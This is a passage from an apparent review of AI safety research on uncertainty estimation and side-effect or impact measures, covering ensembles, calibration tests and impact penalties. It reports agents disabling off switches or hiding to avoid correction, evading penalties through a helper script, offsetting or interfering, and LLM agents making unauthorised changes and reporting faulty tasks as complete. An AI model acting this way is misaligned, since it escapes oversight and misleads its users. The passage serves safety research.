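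Suppose Ann is sure that a coin is fair, while Bob is sure that it has either two heads or two tails and thinks each equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 0.5, so both expect the same loss from any report. If Ann expects a lower loss from reporting a fair coin than from reporting a trick coin, so does Bob, although he would be lying. So no loss on single outcomes can strictly favour the truth for both of them.

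Bengs and colleagues conclude more cautiously that there "seems to be" no such loss, because their theorem covers only two types of loss. The argument about Ann and Bob needs no such conditions, but it rules out only a loss that scores the honest report strictly better than every other. Their theorem also rules out a weaker property, that no other report beats the honest one. This seems too strong, because the squared error of R's mean has that property and meets the theorem's first condition. But this loss gives the same score to every report with the right mean, so it gives no incentive to report the spread honestly.

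A score based on pairs of coin tosses could distinguish Ann's belief from Bob's, because two tosses match half the time if Ann is right and always match if Bob is right. In most machine learning, however, the agent sees at most one outcome for each input and has to assume that similar inputs have similar probabilities. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian. Their result doesn't apply to a Bayesian posterior, which is computed from a prior with Bayes' rule and doesn't have to be trained by scoring Q. But the designer's choice of prior then affects how much uncertainty the agent reports.

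### Data from the wrong place

An agent can misread its posterior even when it calculates it exactly. Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, and measure it with mutual information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other.

The proof uses an example with two regions, pictured here as two servers. All of the disk agent's records come from the office server, where a deleted folder is recoverable half the time, at random. On the archive server, a hidden setting J makes deleted folders either always or never recoverable. The agent considers both values of J equally likely, and nothing that happens on the office server depends on J. The agent must predict whether it could recover a folder it deleted from the archive server.

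Its total uncertainty is 1 bit. If it knew J, it would have none, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. Ten million more records from the office server would not change these numbers, because the records carry no information about J. But the agent can eliminate its uncertainty by deleting one empty folder from the archive server and trying to recover it.

Young's inconsistency theorem follows directly. It says that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both of these statements:

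- Epistemic uncertainty equals the mutual information.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

The first statement implies that the agent's 1 bit of uncertainty about the archive server is entirely epistemic. The second implies that none of it is, so all of it would have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric part is 0.

Young resolves this by asking which data the agent could collect. Let EU be the agent's present epistemic uncertainty, EU_same the lowest value it could reach with unlimited data from the same source, and EU_wide the lowest it could reach with a wider choice of sources. Uncertainty then divides into three kinds:

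| Kind of uncertainty | Size | What removes it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | What remains if J is known | Nothing | Whether the next folder on the office server is recoverable |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | EU − EU_same | More data from the same source | The recovery rate on the office server, for an agent that has few records |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | EU_same − EU_wide | Data from a different source | The setting on the archive server |

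An agent that reports one epistemic number can't tell its designer whether to collect more data or different data.

The example is extreme, but small changes don't remove the problem. Suppose the setting determines the outcome on the archive server only 90 percent of the time. The mutual information is then 0.368 nats. Ten trials on the archive server bring it below 0.007 nats on average, but records from the office server never reduce it. If one record in 10,000 comes from the archive server, more records do eventually help. But a thousand records have a 90 percent chance of including none from that server, so an ordinary amount of data still helps the agent little.

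More data from the same source can even increase the measure. Suppose J and the outcome are two independent coin tosses, and a sensor tells the agent only whether they match. Before the reading, learning J would tell the agent nothing about the outcome, so the mutual information is 0. After the reading, learning J would settle the outcome, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The agent is no less sure of the outcome than before, but its uncertainty has changed from aleatoric to epistemic. Young gives the general rule for how much an observation Z reduces the epistemic uncertainty about a target Y:

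reduction = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)

The first term is how much the agent learns about J from Z, and the second is how much it would learn about J from Z if it already knew Y. The first term can be zero for data from the agent's usual source, and such data never reduce the measure on average. Young computed an example in which two hypotheses about a curve agree wherever there are data and differ beyond that range. The epistemic uncertainty just outside the range rose from 0.01154 nats with 2 observations to 0.01446 with 32. Total uncertainty can't rise on average as data accumulate, so the aleatoric part must have fallen by at least as much.

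This gives a test for whether the usual source carries information about J. If it doesn't, the epistemic uncertainty can't fall as the agent collects more data from it, so a significant fall shows that the source helps. The test found a fall in all ten runs on a problem where the data were useful, and in none of the ten runs on a problem where they were useless. However, the designer has to know all the possible hypotheses and their prior probabilities to run the test. A flat result also doesn't prove the data are useless, because a slow decline can look flat.

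One objection is that nobody means the second statement literally, and that by "reducible" most people probably mean reducible by some data, whatever its source. Young accepts that this reading removes the contradiction but replies that common practice relies on the literal one. Researchers validate a measure by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows, and some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the same source. Even with the looser definition, a disk agent built this way would keep collecting records from the office server.

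### What ensemble disagreement measures

Most designers use an ensemble instead of an exact posterior. Young proves that when the members differ only in their random starting points and the order of training, their disagreement can vanish while real uncertainty remains, or it can reflect only the starting points, depending on the training problem.

Disagreement among ensemble members vanishes when training has a single best solution and every member reaches it. For the archive server, a faithful set of samples from the posterior would contain some models that predict recovery and some that predict loss. But networks trained on many such problems minimize log loss by hedging, so they all learn to predict 0.5, and their agreement looks like knowledge. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the version with a true epistemic uncertainty of 0.368 nats. Their disagreement was 0.231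 nats early in training and 0.00035 nats at the end, about a thousandth of the correct value.

The opposite problem arises when a model has more parameters than the data can determine. Take a linear model with two weights, and suppose the second input is 0 in every training example. Training never changes the second weight, so each member keeps its random starting value. If the second input is 1 in a new case, the members' predictions differ by exactly the spread of those starting values. In general, for linear models trained by gradient descent,

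ensemble variance = α² · ‖Px‖², and Bayesian variance = τ² · ‖Px‖²

Here Px is the part of the new input x that the training data do not constrain, α is the scale of the random starting values, and τ is the scale of the prior. The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². If the designer doubles the starting scale, the variance quadruples, even though the training data are unchanged. Young checked the formula on ensembles of 256 models with 60 parameters and 20 training examples, and the median error was 1.9 percent. The ensemble matched the Bayesian variance only when α equaled τ.

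Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, partly defend ensembles. They use the bootstrap, which trains many models on randomly reweighted copies of the data, and prove that the models' disagreement approaches the true mutual information as data accumulate. They then split this disagreement into a part due to the reweighted data and a part due to the random seeds used in training. The seed part was larger on all four tasks. The data part was 11 percent as large as the seed part on CIFAR-10 and 66 percent as large on a set of 900 photographs of skin lesions. An ordinary ensemble reproduced 84 to 98 percent of the seed part and ranked the test cases in almost the same order.

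The two papers are consistent because the proof by Jain and Bates assumes that the data can identify the right parameters, which is impossible in Young's example. The proof also assumes that training finds the parameters that fit best. If there were only one such set, the random seed would make no difference, but in their experiments it accounted for most of the disagreement. So the networks don't seem to meet the conditions under which the bootstrap is known to be right. Ensembles can still be good at ranking cases, as the earlier results on unfamiliar photographs suggest, but a ranking doesn't give the disk agent a number it can use to calculate expected utility.

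### Testing the reported spread

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test called epistemic calibration. It groups cases by the model's whole distribution over probabilities, whereas an ordinary calibration test groups them by the predicted probability alone. A model passes if the observed frequency in each group equals the mean of that group's distribution.

This is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose the disk agent's ensemble gives each of a hundred folders an average probability of 0.5 of being in use. For fifty of them, every member predicts 0.5, and 35 turn out to be in use. For the other fifty, half the members predict 0 and half predict 1, and 15 of these folders turn out to be in use. Half of the hundred folders are in use, so the ensemble passes the ordinary test. It fails the stricter test because the frequencies in the two groups are 0.7 and 0.3, not 0.5.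 Hoarau proves that if a model passes the stricter test, the spread of its predictions adds no information about the outcome beyond what the mean provides.

Hoarau also presents the test as a check on the size of the spread, and here the claim is weaker than it looks. In an equivalent version of the test, the members' average squared distance from the observed frequency r has to equal the variance v that the ensemble reports. If m is the members' mean prediction, this distance is

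E[(r − prediction)²] = (r − m)² + v

Setting the right-hand side equal to v gives r = m for any v. The test therefore checks the mean within each group but not whether the spread is the right size. Across many offices with different hidden settings, half of the archive servers would allow recovery, so an ensemble whose members all predict 0.5 would pass the test. It would report no epistemic uncertainty, even though one trial on each server could show whether that server allows recovery.

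Hoarau measures failure with an expected epistemic calibration error and proves that the estimate approaches the true error as the numbers of test cases, ensemble members and groups grow. Few cases get the same ten predictions from an ensemble of ten, so Hoarau clusters cases with similar predictions. The main comparison turned CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks, such as telling ships from everything else:

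| Method | Epistemic calibration error across the ten tasks |
|---|---|
| DropConnect (one network with random connections removed) | 0.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (one network with random units switched off) | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Neural network with a Laplace approximation | 0.01 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.00 on nine tasks, 0.24 on one |
| Random forest | 0.03 to 0.04 |

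Bayesian logistic regression did almost perfectly on an artificial problem that suited its assumption of a straight boundary between classes, so a method's result on one problem may not carry over to another. The reported errors also look smaller than the actual ones because they are squared. If every group's mean is wrong by 0.1, the reported error is only 0.01. The disk agent's choice between deleting and archiving depends on a difference of half a percentage point (0.005), which requires far more precision than a score of 0.01 guarantees.

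### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the model's chosen answer can be used directly as a measure of confidence. This probability reflects total uncertainty, so a low value may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the question is ambiguous.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five sets of questions. Most were overconfident, and the more accurate models were not clearly better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which with only 14 models is compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one.

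They also tested whether the probabilities could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one is badly calibrated, but its probabilities separate the two perfectly. They measured this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Falcon 7B answered 29 percent of the questions correctly and scored 0.52, while GPT-4 Turbo answered 87 percent correctly and scored 0.86. Across all the models, this score had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy.

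In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a later version of the study, which had 15 models and included a comparison with base models, the networks before developers tune them for chat. Base models are well calibrated, and earlier work found that their calibration improves with capability. In both kinds of model, the probability of the chosen answer predicts whether it is correct. Plaut concludes that tuning for chat distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. An agent can therefore still use a chat model's probabilities to rank its answers, and can learn a suitable cutoff from labelled examples, but it can't use them directly to calculate an expected utility. The chat models in the 2024 study date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

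Multiple-choice questions are also much simpler than the tasks people now give to agents. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, consider tasks in which an agent takes many actions and receives an observation after each one, such as a reply from a customer or the result of a database search. If entropy measures the uncertainty, the total for a task of T steps is a sum:

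U(task) = U(initial request) + Σ [U(action i | history) + U(observation i | action i, state)]

An agent can estimate the uncertainty of its own actions from its token probabilities, but it has no such probabilities for what a customer will write. Oh and colleagues tested three simple measures that averaged over the agent's own output on simulated customer service tasks. The table shows how well each measure separated successes from failures. A score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

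| Model and type of task | Success rate | Log probability | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecoms | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecoms | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Only the results for GPT-4.1 on telecoms tasks were statistically significant. The last row is based on very few failures, because Kimi-K2.5 completed nearly all of its telecoms tasks.

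Averaging is probably part of the problem, because one bad step can ruin a task and its uncertainty is easily lost in an average over fifty steps. Uncertainty early in a task may also be harmless, because an agent that doesn't know a traveller's dates can ask for them before it books. Other methods have drawbacks too. Running the whole task several times and comparing the results takes a lot of computation, and token probabilities aren't consistently available for many leading models.

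An agent can also treat its own earlier guess as a fact, for example when it guesses which account belongs to a customer and records only the choice. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence and the reasons for any doubt at each step, and keep both in memory. They measured calibration error by comparing the confidence at the last step with whether the task succeeded. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a standard agent had an error of 0.306, and keeping the doubts in memory reduced it to 0.109. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the error fell from 0.335 to 0.185.

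The Brier score also measures how well confidence distinguishes successes from failures. It improved less, falling from 0.258 to 0.220 on ALFWorld and from 0.288 to 0.245 on WebShop.

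## How can the size of an action's effect on the world be measured?

An agent that can estimate its own uncertainty may still be unable to tell whether an action will have a small or large effect. To do that, it needs an impact measure, which quantifies how much an action changes the world compared with a baseline.

The hard part of measuring an action's impact is picking out the changes that matter. Counting every change won't work because, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), whatever an agent does or doesn't do will move some particles, and the differences grow over time.

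Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, break an impact measure into two choices. The designer chooses a baseline, which is the state to compare with, and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. The agent then maximises its ordinary reward minus a penalty:

r(s, a) − β · d(s′, b)

Here s′ is the state that follows action a, b is the baseline state, d is the deviation, and β is a weight that the designer also has to set. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A robot banned from irreversible actions can't make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, the reward for making the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the reward for saving a few seconds by walking through a vase probably won't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

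### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started. This works if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise the penalty also covers changes made by people or natural processes, and the agent can lower it by preventing those changes. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In their example, a conveyor belt in a restaurant carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt because nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten the sushi. Similarly, a disk agent with this baseline would have a reason to stop people from deleting their own files.

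Another baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But the penalty lasts as long as the world differs from the baseline, even if the difference was the purpose of the task. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. In the baseline, the vase breaks. After collecting its reward, the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, a behavior known as offsetting.

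*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is then penalized once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. However, this stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tower, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, in which the agent predicts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for some time, and compares this with doing nothing from the start.

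Rollouts don't solve the whole problem, as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows with another vase. An agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock the vase over. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent gets no further penalty for walking away. The designer wants the agent to offset its action by closing the door, because opening it was only a means to the task, unlike putting the first vase back on the belt, which undoes the task's result.

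Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to the baseline of never having acted. To prevent harmful offsetting, they suggested rewarding every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent loses reward if it undoes its work. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans doubt that this is enough. A reward big enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of those states. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to stop people from switching it off. They conclude that the problem of offsetting is still unsolved.

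Comparing with inaction also assumes that inaction is harmless. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash at almost any moment, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add in *SafeLife 1.0* that such a driver might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action. An expert could define a safer default, such as following the road, but would have to define one for each kind of task.

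Random events also make an action's effect harder to measure. Suppose a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should leave the person alone on those occasions and avoid breaking the vase itself on the others. To do this, it needs to know what would have happened this time without it, and an average over all the possibilities doesn't provide this information. In a simulation, a programmer can rerun the same random events without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could do this in the real world.

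### Low impact compared with a world without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein were concerned with an AI that might become much more powerful than people, and they used the strictest form of the inaction baseline, a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. The AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u is the utility of its task, R measures its impact and μ is a weight. They put an upper limit on u but not on R, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by an enormous gain.

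Let X be the event that the AI is switched on. One version of R describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is the list of their values, then

R = max |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | not X)|, where the maximum runs over all possible lists v.

The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these variables. But R can be tiny even when a variable changes greatly, because with so many variables, each complete list of their values is extremely improbable. Suppose the variables are twenty independent fair coins, and the AI fixes one to always land heads. No list's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is almost zero. A standard alternative, half the sum of the absolute differences, would give 0.5. The maximum difference seems a poor choice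 of measure, though Armstrong and Levinstein offered it only as one possibility.

Another version asks how much the news that the AI is on would matter to someone. It takes a large set of utility functions u′ and a large set of facts about the world:

One measure of the size of an action's effect is R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, not X)|, where the maximum is over the functions u′ and the collections of facts S. R is the largest difference in the expected value of any u′ between X happening and X not happening, given the same facts S.

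In another version, an ideal observer examines the evidence left after, say, fifty years to work out whether the AI had ever been on. Impact is measured by how much of that evidence the observer would need before one answer became ten times better supported than the other. The more evidence the observer needs, the lower the impact.

All these versions count only effects that someone could predict. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for the candidate who wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't count this large effect as high impact, because many trivial events could have had the same effect and the AI could not foresee it.

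A low-impact AI might be useless, since even the news that it had done something could change the future. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest several ways to allow effects that people want. In one, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if given both an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate. An AI called Alice cares only about worlds in which a second AI, Bob, is off, and Bob cares only about worlds in which Alice is off. Alice can supply the x-coordinate and still count as low impact, because in the worlds she cares about, nobody supplies the y-coordinate and the laser misses. Bob can supply the y-coordinate for the same reason, so together they deflect the asteroid.

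### Reachability

A different way to measure deviation is to ask what the agent could still do afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum runs over policies. If the agent can get to y in two steps and γ is 0.9, the reachability is 0.81. If it can never get there, the reachability is 0.

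The simplest measure based on this is unreachability, 1 − R(s′; b), which is how hard it is to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change. Breaking one vase therefore gets the same score as breaking a hundred, and once a cook has broken an egg, setting the kitchen on fire doesn't raise the score.

Relative reachability instead averages the loss of reachability over all states y, of which there are n:

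d(s′, b) = (1/n) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s′; y), 0)

Suppose the disk agent's folder can be on the disk, archived or deleted. The agent can archive, restore or delete it in one step, but can't bring it back once it is deleted. With γ = 0.9, archiving lowers the reachability of "on the disk" from 1 to 0.9 and lowers nothing else, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. Deleting lowers the reachability of "on the disk" from 1 to 0 and of "archived" from 0.9 to 0, so the penalty is 1.9/3, or about 0.63.

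Relative reachability increases with the size of the damage but soon levels off. If there are ten such folders and γ is 1, deleting one of them makes two thirds of all possible states unreachable. Deleting two makes 89 percent unreachable, so deleting the other eight can add only 11 percentage points. An agent whose task requires it to delete two folders therefore has little reason to spare the rest.

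### Attainable utility

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the attainable utility of goal i, meaning how well the agent could do on that goal if it took action a now and pursued the goal as well as possible from then on. The penalty adds up the changes compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

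penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Suppose the disk agent has two auxiliary goals, with these attainable utilities:

| Goal | Do nothing | Archive | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover an old file | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Store a large new file | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Archiving makes old files slightly harder to recover, a change of 0.1, and makes much more room for new ones, a change of 0.6. For deleting, the changes are 1.0 and 0.8. The penalty for each action is the sum of its changes, which is 0.7 for archiving and 1.8 for deleting. If the agent subtracts these penalties from the expected utilities of 6.95 and 7.90, it gets 6.25 for archiving and 6.10 for deleting, so it archives the folder. A smaller weight on the penalty would reverse the choice. Turner and colleagues also divide the penalty by the total attainable utility of doing nothing, here 1.2, so that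 the units of the auxiliary rewards don't affect the result.

Most of the penalty for archiving is for a gain, which looks perverse because the agent's job is to make room. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent might gain by avoiding correction. Suppose its designers notice a mistake in its reward and are about to switch it off. If the agent does nothing, it will be switched off and can then achieve almost no goal. If it hides, its attainable utilities stay high, which is a gain compared with doing nothing. A measure that counted only losses would not penalise hiding. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage improvements people want.

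The auxiliary goals don't need to include the right goal. Turner and colleagues argue that very different goals often depend on the same things. Broken factory equipment makes it harder to produce any kind of widget, so an agent that protects its ability to make one kind will probably protect its ability to make others. Turner and colleagues could therefore use random reward functions as the auxiliary goals in their experiments.

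Comparing an action with a single step of inaction can greatly understate a delayed effect. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays switched on, γ is 0.996, and people will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it disables the switch now, its attainable utility is 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so its attainable utility is 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the shutdown it avoided would have removed nearly all of that 250. Using a rollout of inaction that continues past the shutdown gives a much larger penalty.

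### Future tasks

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive an impact measure from a simple account of why side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. If it has broken the vase, it can't put flowers in it. The agent receives a bonus for its ability to complete an unknown future task. Each task i is to reach some goal state, F(i) is its probability, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need from state s. Apart from scaling factors, the bonus is

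Σ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

This bonus gives the agent an incentive to interfere. If the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer do any task that involves it, so the agent gets more reward by taking the dish away. In a two-state version of the problem with γ = 0.99, the agent gets more reward by interfering unless the task that requires the dish to be gone is at least a hundred times as likely as the task that requires the dish.

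The remedy is to imagine a second agent that starts from the baseline state b and attempts the same task. The bonus arrives only when both have reached the goal:

Σ F(i) · E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(b))]

The slower of the two determines the bonus, so the agent can never earn more than it would by following the baseline. An agent without a task of its own therefore gains nothing by departing from the baseline and has no incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues prove this for environments without chance events. In these environments, the bonus also gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline, so it levels off in the same way when the agent deletes several folders.

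### Experiments in small environments

The first experiments used gridworlds, which are simple simulated rooms made of squares. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in versions of the sushi and vase problems and in a third gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box aside or take a shorter route that permanently traps the box in a corner.

With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led agents to take the sushi. With the baseline of never having acted, most versions that discounted distant states led agents to put the vase back on the belt. With the stepwise baseline, both measures avoided these faults. Unreachability failed in the box world with every baseline, because moving the box in either direction was irreversible. These results may be optimistic, since the researchers chose the weight β for each penalty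 and world using a performance score that the agent could not see and that a designer would not have in a new environment.

Turner and colleagues tested variants of attainable utility in five gridworlds, with 30 random reward functions as auxiliary goals. The table shows which agents got the best possible outcome.

| Penalty | Crate: no wedging in a corner | Person: no collision | Off switch: left working | Vase: not put back on the belt | Pallet: no interference |
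|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The same, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The penalized agents in the table had perfect models of their worlds and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model could not use rollouts, and it disabled the off switch. Relative reachability did worse than attainable utility in these tests, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it also used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. So the table is better evidence for those two design choices than for measuring attainable goals instead of reachable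 states.

To test the future-tasks method, Krakovna and colleagues added puzzles in which an agent collects coins and can trap boxes against walls. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent whose extra reward depended only on reversibility lost that reward whether or not it also trapped boxes. It trapped two boxes in one puzzle and three in a larger one, as many as an agent without the extra reward. An agent using the exact future-tasks method trapped none in the smaller puzzle, but the method ran out of memory on the larger one. A neural network approximation averaged 0.53 side effects in the smaller puzzle and 1.04 in the larger.

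Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife as a harder test. Its levels are grids in which cells live or die according to the rules of Conway's Game of Life, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building or removing patterns, but none for leaving the green patterns around it intact. The side-effect score compares where green cells are after the agent acts with where they would have been without the agent. In an example from *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, by Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, an agent that destroys four of seven green cells scores 4/7. Destroying all seven scores 1, but an agent that causes many new green cells to grow can score more than 1, so the test itself relies on a debatable measure of deviation.

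Wainwright and Eckersley tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On a building task without random events, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 2 cut the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.13, but it also cut performance from 0.48 to 0.27 of the maximum. In one task with "spawners", which produce yellow cells at random, a weight of 0.5 raised the disturbance of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. The agents were destroying new yellow cells to bring the level closer to its starting state, just as the agent in the restaurant takes away the sushi.

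In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. An agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, and that number became the auxiliary reward. The table compares agents trained with the resulting penalty to agents trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

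| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

A plain penalty on changed cells caused fewer side effects than the attainable utility penalty in the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward, and usually none when there were spawners. This fits the theory, because a plain penalty doesn't distinguish the agent's effects from random growth. It is harder to explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, since a wider range of goals should protect more of what people value. Turner and colleagues suspected that the attainable utility penalty might have helped partly by guiding the agent's learning, in which case not all of the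 improvement came from measuring impact well.

### Tests of language-model agents

Language models now act through email, calendars and databases, where nobody can list every state. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects research on these agents to relative reachability, but notes that researchers have mostly studied language models' risky actions at the testing stage. Recent tests record whether an agent oversteps its permission or does something irreversible, but don't calculate how much the agent changed.

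*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark of 201 office tasks. For each task, the designers list the changes the user has authorised, and every other change counts as collateral damage:

damage = changes made − changes authorised

The baseline is therefore a list of permissions. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series and the agent also cancels the whole series, cancelling the series counts as damage. Eleven models did each task once. They completed 89.2 percent of the tasks but made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of runs, and 12.8 percent of the successful runs included such a change. The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

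The models overstepped most often when requests were ambiguous. A user might ask the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan when Alice has sent two with the same subject. The instructions told the models to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8 percent of runs. The damage rate on the other tasks was 8.4 percent. These figures count how often the models overstepped, not how much harm they did, so forwarding the wrong email counts as much as cancelling a year of meetings.

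The benchmark also leaves out actions that only read information. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests situations where reading something permanently removes an option the agent will need later. The agent has to work out that a change is possible only until it looks. A measure based on attainable utility would in principle count such a read, but a list of altered files would miss it.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) studies faults that leave an agent unsure whether a request went through, so it may try again and, for example, send an email twice. GPT-6 Sol duplicated an action in 20 percent of episodes with a fault, Claude Opus 5.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26 percent. The agents were no more careful with irreversible actions such as emails than with others. Across 1,279 episodes with a duplicate, they reported the task as completed in 90 percent, and in 80 percent they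 also listed no action as uncertain.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) finds that memory of past work can also make agents less careful. It gives an agent the memory of a harmless earlier session, such as cleaning up files, and then an unrelated task, such as changing payment details. It measures whether the agent does something irreversible without first asking the user or running a check that would have revealed a problem.

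### Evasion through a second agent

An agent might avoid an impact penalty by getting another agent to do the work. Suppose the disk agent writes a script that deletes one old folder every night. With the stepwise baseline and no rollout, writing the script incurs almost no penalty, because all the files are still there and the agent could still cancel the script. After that, the deletions happen even if the agent does nothing, so they are part of the baseline and aren't penalized either.

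A long enough inaction rollout answers this objection because it penalizes the agent for the later deletions when the agent writes the script. The version Turner and colleagues used compares the two futures at a single later step and misses anything after it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added up the differences at all later steps, with less weight on distant ones. But the agent still has to predict what its helper will do, which may be hard if the helper is as capable as the agent. The baseline of never having acted accounts for the script's effects however long it runs, but it encourages offsetting.

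Attainable utility can also miss harm to other people, even with longer rollouts, because it measures only what the agent could achieve. Suppose the agent moves the folder to a server that only its helper can read, and the helper returns any file the agent asks for. The agent can still recover an old file, so the goal of recovering one adds nothing to the penalty, but the folder's owner has lost access to everything in it. A designer could measure what the owner can achieve instead, but would then need a model of people and their goals.

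Armstrong and Levinstein raised the related problem that many low-impact AIs might together have a large effect. They suggested making each AI indifferent to the others, but called this a patch. Its limits are clear from the example of Alice and Bob, two AIs that are indifferent to each other and still deflect an asteroid. An AI might also alter the part of itself that estimates its impact. One reply is that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its later versions were too, but Armstrong and Levinstein did not find this fully reassuring.

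### Dependence on how states are described

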